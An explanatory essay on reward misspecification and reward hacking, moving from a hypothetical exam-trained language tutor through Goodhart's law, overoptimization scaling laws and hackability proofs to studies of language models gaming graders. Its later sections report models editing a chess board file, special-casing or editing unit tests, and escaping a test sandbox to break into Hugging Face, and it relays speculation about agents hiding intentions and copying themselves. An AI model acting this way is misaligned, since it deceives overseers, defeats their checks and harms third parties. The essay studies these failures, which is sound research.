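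Next, they check what the exam measures. It records a student's answers on one day, so it doesn't measure what the student remembers a year later. It also can't distinguish knowledge from cheating. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies homework because the reward is for correct answers. A tutor rewarded for those answers could supply them to the student.

The designers should separately check what actions the tutor can take. It talks to students all term, so it can influence who takes the exam. Suppose five students would score 40 marks and five would score 20, for an average of 30. If the tutor discourages the weaker five from taking the exam, the average rises to 40 although nobody has learned more. Counting an absent student as zero would remove that incentive. The designers should also prevent the tutor from accessing the exam questions and the marking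 system.

Developers could train the tutor quickly on simulated students. But simulated students may never get bored, so the tutor might learn to drill them for six hours at a time, which no child would tolerate. With real students, a school system with 1,000 pupils and three terms a year would produce 3,000 exam results annually. At that rate, matching the number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days would take more than 1,600 years.

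The tutor has no natural opponent, but the designers can appoint an examiner to write new questions that expose what students have not understood. The examiner would do part of what the other player does in Go.

The tutor's reward is therefore a proxy in almost every respect. New exam words and a rule for absences are easy to add, but measuring students' conversation a year later is expensive, and the results arrive too late to guide most of the training. A sensible school might still use the exam as a reward for a tutor that can only choose exercises. It should be much more reluctant if the tutor can also message students freely, because each new kind of action gives the tutor another possible way to raise marks without teaching.

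### The case for real-world measurements

Silver and Sutton would also use exam results to reward a language tutor, which they see as an improvement on current practice. Developers of language models often reward an answer because a person approves of it. That person judges the advice or lesson plan before anyone has acted on it, so the reward doesn't depend on what happens. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and propose "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, instead.

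They mainly argue that a system that depends on a rater's approval can't discover a strategy the rater undervalues. A rater might well have undervalued AlphaGo's Move 37. People can still supply grounded rewards, as long as they report consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was good, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

Silver and Sutton accept that one measurement can't represent everything a user might want. They suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. For "help me learn Spanish", it could use exam results. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response. The system would therefore optimise at two levels: the agent for higher measurements, and the reward network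 for better user feedback.

A simplified fitness reward shows how this could work:

reward = *a* × thousands of steps + *b* × hours of sleep

When *a* and *b* are both 1, a plan with 20,000 steps and six hours of sleep scores 26. A plan with 10,000 steps and eight hours scores 18, so the agent recommends the first. The user follows it, becomes exhausted and complains. If the network lowers *a* to 0.1, the scores become 8 and 9, and the agent recommends the second plan instead.

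Silver and Sutton argue that designers could correct many misaligned rewards this way, by trial and error. They compare it with how people set goals for each other and revise those goals when they notice someone gaming the system. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working independently over long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

The earlier cases support only part of their argument. Grounding would have fixed the gripper's reward, because the object's height doesn't depend on the camera angle. But the Lego arm's reward was already a physical measurement, and the boat in Coast Runners did hit its targets, so a reward can measure real consequences and still measure the wrong ones.

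### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn by experience, but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he describes ways an agent could earn the rewards in Silver and Sutton's examples without achieving the goals. If a wearable tracker counts steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. If exam results measure Spanish skills, it could bribe or threaten the examiner. If users' feedback affects the reward, it could force them to give positive feedback.

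Adjusting the reward doesn't necessarily help. In the fitness example, suppose the shaken tracker records 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for eight hours. With *a* at 0.1, this scores 18, twice the gentle plan's score, and it scores higher than that plan for any *a* above zero. Setting *a* to zero removes the incentive to shake the tracker, but also removes the reward for exercise. The agent would then be rewarded only for the user's sleep, which Byrnes points out it could increase by drugging the user.

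Byrnes generalises this by imagining a system that can adjust the weights on 100 measurements. If every combination rewards some dangerous behaviour, even a clever method for choosing among them can't find a safe one. He admits that Silver and Sutton's description is vague and that he may have misread it. A neural network could use a more complicated formula, for example one that ignores steps that don't come with a faster heartbeat. Byrnes expects each such fix to leave another, similar loophole. He gives examples of this but no proof, so he makes a stronger case against the obvious options than against every possible one.

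The disagreement also depends on what the agent can do. A program that only chooses vocabulary exercises can't bribe an examiner. But Silver and Sutton want agents that use computers, run experiments and pursue goals for years, because they expect such agents to find better strategies. They deliberately give up the restriction to legal moves that protects Go's result. Byrnes considers rewards that cover only a short period, such as fitness over the next hour. These might reduce the agent's incentive to seize control of the measurements, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

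Byrnes thinks trial and error works well for current systems. If a boat drives in circles, its designers can switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He predicts that this would stop working if an agent could plan well enough to treat that intervention as an obstacle, hide its intentions and copy itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's method relies on people noticing a problem while they can still correct it. Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes describes and tested the method on it, so his prediction rests on reasoning about the algorithms. A milder version of the problem can occur without such an agent. A user who sees a rising step count may report satisfaction without knowing about the paint shaker, much as the raters approved of the gripper.

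Silver discussed the problem on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. The example was an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world in them. Silver suggested that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course once it began to cause distress, but added, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers." Byrnes replies that an agent could also learn to suppress or fake the signs of distress.

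Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the larger plan. The Decoder reports that his new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, describes it as committed to reinforcement learning, in which the person training the model sets the reward. That description does not explain how anyone would choose a reward for a system meant to learn almost everything.

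The choice of reward would matter even more than it does for a language model. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing as investors in the company, say that its system will have no pre-training, the stage in which language models learn from human text. Byrnes argues that language models get much of their apparent kindness from imitating that text, and that an agent trained without it would be indifferent to people unless its reward made it care. AlphaGo Zero also learned without human examples, and everything it learned to pursue came from its reward. That was safe because the reward was for winning at Go and it could only play the game.

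## Measuring how far a proxy can be optimised

A school could reasonably train its Spanish tutor on exam marks for a while, even though the marks only stand in for conversation, but problems start when training optimises the marks too far. Goodhart's law states the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern wording to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. The law is too blunt to guide training, because many proxies work well at first and a designer needs to know for how long.

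### Why a good proxy can fail

Suppose the school could see both students' exam marks and how long they can hold a conversation a year later. Conversation length measures the intended goal, so we can call it the true reward. The figures are invented.

| What the tutor does | Exam marks (proxy) | Minutes of conversation (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Sets no work | 5 | 1 |
| B. Teaches one lesson a week | 15 | 4 |
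| C. Teaches three lessons a week | 25 | 7 |
| D. Teaches every day | 30 | 8 |
| E. Drills last term's exam words | 40 | 3 |
| F. Hands out the exam answers | 50 | 0 |

If human tutors behave like A to D, the exam looks excellent, because its correlation with conversation across those four rows is 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. A program that learned to move from A to D would improve on both measures. With more training or more freedom, it would find E and then F, and across all six rows the correlation is slightly negative. The exam hasn't changed, but the program now behaves in ways that nobody considered when they judged the exam a good measure.

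Random error in the proxy causes a milder problem. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus unrelated noise, and both follow normal distributions. A policy with a very high proxy score probably owes part of that score to noise. Gao and colleagues show that the share of its lead over the average policy that reflects true reward is, on average, V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal, a policy 4 points above average on the proxy is on average only 2 points above average on the true reward. Raising the proxy score further still raises the true reward on average.

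An actual decline, like the one from D to E, needs a different explanation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a grader trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. They think this kind of failure, outside the range of the grader's training data, causes most of the decline in their experiments.

### When a proxy is hackable

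In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if at least one change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the table, moving from D to E adds 10 marks and takes away five minutes of conversation, so the exam is hackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, switching from one set of rooms to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot gets more proxy reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but the true reward is 1 instead of 2. Leaving something out of a reward can therefore be harmless, but only if what is left out never outweighs what remains.

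Even the harmless version fails once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 40% and otherwise does nothing. Its proxy reward averages 0.8 and its true reward averages 1.2. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every time, the proxy reward rises to 1 but the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. For the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The simplest version of the proof assumes that a pair of rewards is unhackable and that neither is constant:

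1. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both.
2. Toss a weighted coin that picks the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise in a straight line from their minimum to their maximum.
3. For any other policy, there is a value of λ at which the coin toss earns the same proxy reward, and a value at which it earns the same true reward.
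4. If those two values differ, choose a λ between them. The coin toss now does better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
5. The two values must therefore match for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

For the robot that cleans only the attic, the two values are 1/2 and 1/3, and the 40% coin lies between them. This version requires a policy that remembers the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory, using the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Considering only a finite list of policies can avoid the problem, as it did for the robot before it could toss coins, but considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't.

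The theorem proves that a bad change exists, but not that training will reach it. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, and they call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if the only bad change lowers the true reward by a trivial amount, or involves a policy that no learning algorithm would reach. For example, a tutor whose training stops at D never encounters the faults in the exam. The theorem therefore gives no estimate of how much optimisation is safe.

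In Go, whether the margin is a hackable proxy for winning depends on whether results are uncertain. If every policy always produced the same result against a fixed opponent, a policy that won would always have a larger margin than one that lost. Winning would then be what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification of the margin, because it ignores some differences between policies but reverses none. When results are uncertain, a risky fight can have a higher expected margin but a lower chance of winning than a safe move, so the two rewards are hackable. The definition is symmetric, so rewarding only wins would also be a hackable proxy for someone who wanted large margins.

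KataGo's mixture of win and score rewards is also hackable if the goal is only to win, however small the weight on the score. KataGo became one of the strongest Go programs anyway. Rejecting every hackable reward would have ruled this one out, so it makes sense to also measure how much optimising a reward harms the true goal.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse when their reward is wrong. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the agents on a true reward that was not used in training. Their main measure of capability was the size of the neural network, which they varied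 by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

The clearest case is a self-driving car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all eleven cars to 80 km/h, while stopping one lets the other ten drive at 100 km/h. Stopping the car raises the average speed from 80 to about 91 km/h, but that car never finishes its commute.

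A designer watching the smaller networks would have had little warning, because they did roughly what the designer wanted. Checking that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have been enough either, since Pan and colleagues found that agents often sacrificed true reward even when the two had a strong positive correlation.

More capable agents sometimes earned more true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and scored more by passing checkpoints. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. With that proxy, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

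Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies by hand, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. Their choice of true reward in the insulin task is also debatable. The proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so an agent that kept the patient healthier at greater expense counted as misaligned, though many doctors would prefer it.

### A curve that rises and then falls

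Gao and colleagues measured the decline more precisely, using language models. Such models are often trained with a reward model, which scores answers and is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Because human choices are expensive to collect, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. They could then optimise answers for a proxy's score and measure how the gold score changed.

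They did this either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence. For each answer, this compares the new policy's probability with the original policy's, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and averages the result over the new policy's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it has a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

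KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Gao and colleagues write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fit the gold score R, measured from the original model's average:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's faults reduce that gain later. Both can depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. This example of the first curve uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are convenient values, not fitted ones. With ten answers, the KL divergence is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so *d* is 1.18 and R is 1.18 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.18) = 0.83.

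| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is at *d* = α/(2β), which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 gives a higher proxy score than the best of ten, but a worse answer. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, so the fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

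One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model rated it above the sponge. Results for single questions are noisy, but the gold model is also itself a proxy for human judgement, and the experiment can't measure errors that come from the gap between that model and human judgement.

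Larger proxies and more data generally raised the peak gold score, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks did more harm. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they suggest that a larger language model may not optimise its reward any harder.

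### What later work confirmed and changed

Both experiments used systems that are small and old by current standards, but the rise and fall also appears in more recent work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

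In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked the grader. With a weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the grader newly credited at first and 65% by the end. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain. The share of wrongly credited criteria grew by about the same amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which supports the finding that policy size matters little. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

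Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less hacking in larger models, although the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best conditions tested. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a size threshold in one environment, similar to the sudden drops Pan and colleagues saw. In that environment, hacking appeared only once models also showed signs of understanding how to exploit the grader. Designers therefore can't assume that a larger model will be safer or more dangerous under the same reward.

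The advice on choosing a grader has changed more. Gao and colleagues had suspected that two reward models with equal accuracy on test data would hold up equally well under optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that accuracy can be misleading. They trained models to write stories using two kinds of grader, one that reasoned in words before choosing the better of two stories and one that answered immediately. The reasoning graders were more accurate on a fixed test set, but the immediate ones trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

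In one of these runs, the writer trained by a reasoning grader reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a writer trained by an immediate grader of the same size peaked at 961. The two kinds of grader were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. The gold ratings came from another model, which agreed with the votes of Reddit readers on 79% of story pairs. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. Larger graders did help, even when they were already larger than the writer.

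Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the original policy mostly risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly, since ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%.

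Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, closely fit the predicted effect of data. But a formula using log M without the square root fit almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy preferences. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

A designer would also like to know whether the curve has only one peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) states a theorem that, under best-of-*n*, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the answers in the top 10% by proxy score are good, those in the top 0.1% are bad, and those in the top 0.001% are good again. The expected true reward then rises, falls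 and rises again as *n* grows. A designer can safely assume a single peak only if answer quality rises once and then falls as the proxy score increases.

### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who can't measure the true reward can't tell when it has peaked and stop optimising the proxy there. But they often have a policy whose behaviour they already accept, such as the policy of human tutors or of a language model before reinforcement learning. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a reference policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

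Suppose human tutors choose A, B, C and D equally often, except that one in 1,000 hands out the exam answers. None of them drills last term's words. Their students manage five minutes of conversation on average, and the correlation between marks and minutes of conversation is 0.986. A program that always hands out the answers is reward hacking, because its students can't hold a conversation at all. A program whose students got 45 marks and managed six minutes would not be reward hacking, because six minutes is above the human average. The exam would still be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because D produces lower marks but longer conversations than this program does.

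Staying close to the reference policy limits the damage because it keeps rare behaviour rare. Suppose human tutors hand out answers 0.1% of the time, and the program may do nothing more than ten times as often as they do. It can then hand out answers at most 1% of the time. It can still teach every day much more often than they do.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee:

true gain/σ<sub>true</sub> ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain/σ<sub>proxy</sub> − √((1 − r²)χ²))

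The gains are relative to the reference policy, *r* is the correlation, and each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. The distance χ² is the average ratio of each action's new frequency to its old one, weighted by how often the new policy takes the action, minus 1. A tutor that teaches every day makes D about four times as common, so χ² is about 3. The formula guarantees at least 2.4 extra minutes of conversation, and the actual gain is 3. Handing out answers every time makes F 1,000 times as common, so χ² is 999, and the formula allows a loss of up to 5.9 minutes. The formula guarantees nothing for E, because the reference policy never does it.

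Laidlaw and colleagues train a policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty for its distance from a reference policy. For language models, designers usually base this penalty on the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared how often the two policies reached each situation. This second comparison matters in their insulin simulator, where the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy rewards saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the reference policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range.

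| True reward (higher is better) | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a limit, every policy ended up far worse than its reference. The usual KL limit prevented most of the damage but brought no improvement in the insulin task, where the broader limit helped a great deal. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting actions and limiting situations are equivalent. The results make all the limits look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, while a designer who can't see the true reward would have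 to guess which strength to use.

A small KL divergence does not prove safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Early in training, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. Training software often averages the divergence over tokens, the word fragments that models write. If that happened here, 0.007 per token would add up to about 2 over a 300-token answer. Gao and colleagues had already warned that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted only like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

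Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

### What this would have cost AlphaGo

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, faulty objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can make the result safe and valuable, but too tight a limit rules out good behaviour as well as bad.

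Limiting how far AlphaGo could depart from human play could have made Move 37 very unlikely. Google put the chance of a human player choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. If AlphaGo could play no move more than ten times as often as humans do, it would have played Move 37 at most once in every 1,000 such positions.

A KL limit is less strict. Playing the move with certainty gives a KL divergence of log 10,000, or 9.2, in that position. With a limit of 1 per position, AlphaGo could have played it about 16% of the time. If the limit applied to the average over the game, AlphaGo could have played the move with certainty by playing like a human elsewhere, since 9.2 spread over its 106 moves is less than 0.09 each. The χ² distance in that position would be 9,999, so a χ² limit would restrict the move far more.

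A program also has to discover that such a move is good. If it learns by trying moves about as often as humans play them, it will try this one about once in 10,000 visits to the position. AlphaGo's self-play training had no penalty for departing from human moves, and AlphaGo Zero had no human reference policy.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, the strength of the penalty depends on √(1 − r²). DeepMind could do without one because the reward and the goal were both winning, which makes *r* equal to 1 and the penalty zero. With the Spanish exam, *r* is below 1, so the school would need the penalty. The tutor would then be unlikely to hand out exam answers, but it would be just as unlikely to adopt a better way of teaching that human tutors almost never use.

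## Testing language models trained on graded tasks

Developers pre-train a language model to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to improve on that imitation, much as DeepMind did with AlphaGo's first network. They give the model a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader assigns a reward to its answer. When software can check the answer, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

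In a common version, the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two attempts pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a learning signal of +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. If one passing attempt fixed the bug and the other deleted the test that exposed it, both get +0.75.

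### Graders, from proof checkers to other models

The graders below run from the one most like Go's result to the one least like it.

| Grader | What earns the reward | How a model could earn it without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A proof in which every step is valid | Proving a statement that doesn't mean what its author intended |
| Answer checker | A final answer that matches a stored one | Guessing, or finding the stored answer |
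| Unit tests | Code that gives the expected output for certain inputs | Writing code that works only for those inputs, or changing the tests |
| Another model | An answer that the model rates highly | Writing something that only looks good to that model |

A proof checker such as Lean requires every step to be written in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A confident tone or a longer argument therefore doesn't help a proof pass. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, learned to write Lean proofs by combining a language model with AlphaZero, the general game-playing method that grew out of AlphaGo Zero.

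The checker can't verify that the formal statement is the one its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> = *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is a whole number above 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when translating it, the statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A model rewarded for proving or disproving the statement can then earn the reward with that one-line counterexample. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, almost any claim about every even prime number greater than 2 is easy to prove, since there are none.

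Programmers had to write Go's scoring rule correctly only once, but every new mathematics problem needs its own translation into a formal statement, and each translation can contain a mistake. A mistake probably does little harm during training, because proving the wrong statement is still practice in proving, but it matters when someone relies on the theorem.

Answer checkers leave a wider gap, because they ignore how the model reached its answer. A model that guesses on questions with four options gets, on average, a quarter of the reward without knowing anything. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They cover only a few of the possible inputs, and a model that works as an agent may be able to open the test file. A model acting as grader has no fixed answer to compare with, and its mistakes can become part of the reward, as in the medical answers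 that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

### Chess with access to the computer

When AlphaGo fell behind after Lee Sedol's move 78, it could only play more moves or resign. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put language models in a similarly hopeless position by telling them to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. Unlike AlphaGo, the models also had access to the computer running the game. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues published the results in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025).

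Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026), which draws on the paper's August 2025 version, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs. The model edited the file that stored the board and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Two other OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, made no attempts, but their runs often failed for technical reasons, so they may never have got far enough to try.

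GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed the board only when Palisade's prompt emphasized the opponent's strength. Ward adds that Palisade's judges disagreed on up to a quarter of the runs, and that all the results come from a single task. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that some models changed the board when they could not win by playing chess.

In July 2026, OpenAI deliberately switched off its usual safeguards while testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The models escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ward recounts that they opened five customer datasets whose names suggested solutions to the benchmarks they were working on. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the evaluation, though it is not certain.

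### Gaming or an ambiguous instruction?

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a different chess test with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to the prompt, the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" against the best algorithms, and only a win would score. Astra could reach a chess engine on the machine. It used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned using the engine in its final output.

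Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a short file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the file first in all five runs, did not use the engine and lost every game.

Hoang argues that the original instruction was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so Astra could reasonably count the tools on the machine as part of its ability, as an accountant might count a spreadsheet. On this reading, the first result shows that Astra failed to infer an unstated rule, not that it knowingly broke one.

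Five runs are too few to rule out frequent engine use, because a model that used the engine 40% of the time would still avoid it in all five runs about 8% of the time. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each, and ran the five most promising ten more times each. Three definitions that mentioned reasoning produced no engine use in 30 runs combined, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the true rate were 10%. With "your ability" changed to "your own reasoning" and no separate file, the model used the engine in one of ten runs. With a definition that said only "Your own knowledge.", it used the engine in three of ten.

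In a reply to the post, Brendan Long objected that this kind of precision is the danger. Hoang could test 41 wordings because the behaviour to prevent was already known, but someone using an AI system for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they meant.

Both points can be right because they concern different questions. Specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. They wanted to measure Astra's chess, but the high score came from Stockfish's, so the first result is gaming whether or not Astra understood the problem. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block also gamed its specification without understanding what its designers wanted. The second result suggests that Astra was not trying to win by any means, since it accepted a score of zero once the rule was clear. Its silence about the engine counts slightly against it, although it was not asked how it had played.

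Ambiguous instructions are a weaker excuse for the attack on Hugging Face. Ward cites Girish Gupta of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who read the public ExploitGym prompts and found explicit limits on targets and methods. Gupta concluded that, unless OpenAI had radically changed the task, attacking another company did not follow the instructions.

### Tasks with no honest solution

A researcher can remove much of the ambiguity by designing a task that nobody can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the unit tests in existing sets of coding problems. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, the altered test might require it to reject 7. A correct program would fail this test, so the researchers count it as cheating when a program passes by including a special line that returns "not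 prime" for 7.

The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it, so that, for example, the same function must both accept and reject 7. The benchmark contains 103 hard programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software projects, each in both versions. For the software projects, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original repair or with no repair.

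In their main experiments, they told models to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Some models edited the tests, which was prohibited. Others obeyed the prohibition and found another way to pass. One program returned an object that tested as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers. Another counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

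These rates depend heavily on the instructions. With the loosest wording, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. But the loosest wording required the model to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A model that passed the tests had obeyed half of a contradictory instruction, so those runs are poor evidence of cheating, and the figures from the strictest wording are more useful.

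Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a faulty task for a person and stop. With that option, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some of the cheating therefore came from a setup that kept sending failed attempts back to the model for another try.

ImpossibleBench can't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work, because an honest attempt at its tasks always fails. A model that cheats on half of the impossible repairs might solve most possible ones properly. The benchmark is better for comparing models and instructions, since a pass on an impossible task is much easier to interpret than a pass on a normal one.

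### Hidden tests

Designers can also hide some tests from the model. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and it can see tests for three of them. A program that stores the three expected answers passes all of them but fails on a hidden fourth list. If 100 programs pass the visible tests and only 80 of them pass the hidden ones, the other 20 are worth inspecting, because some will contain ordinary bugs rather than stored answers.

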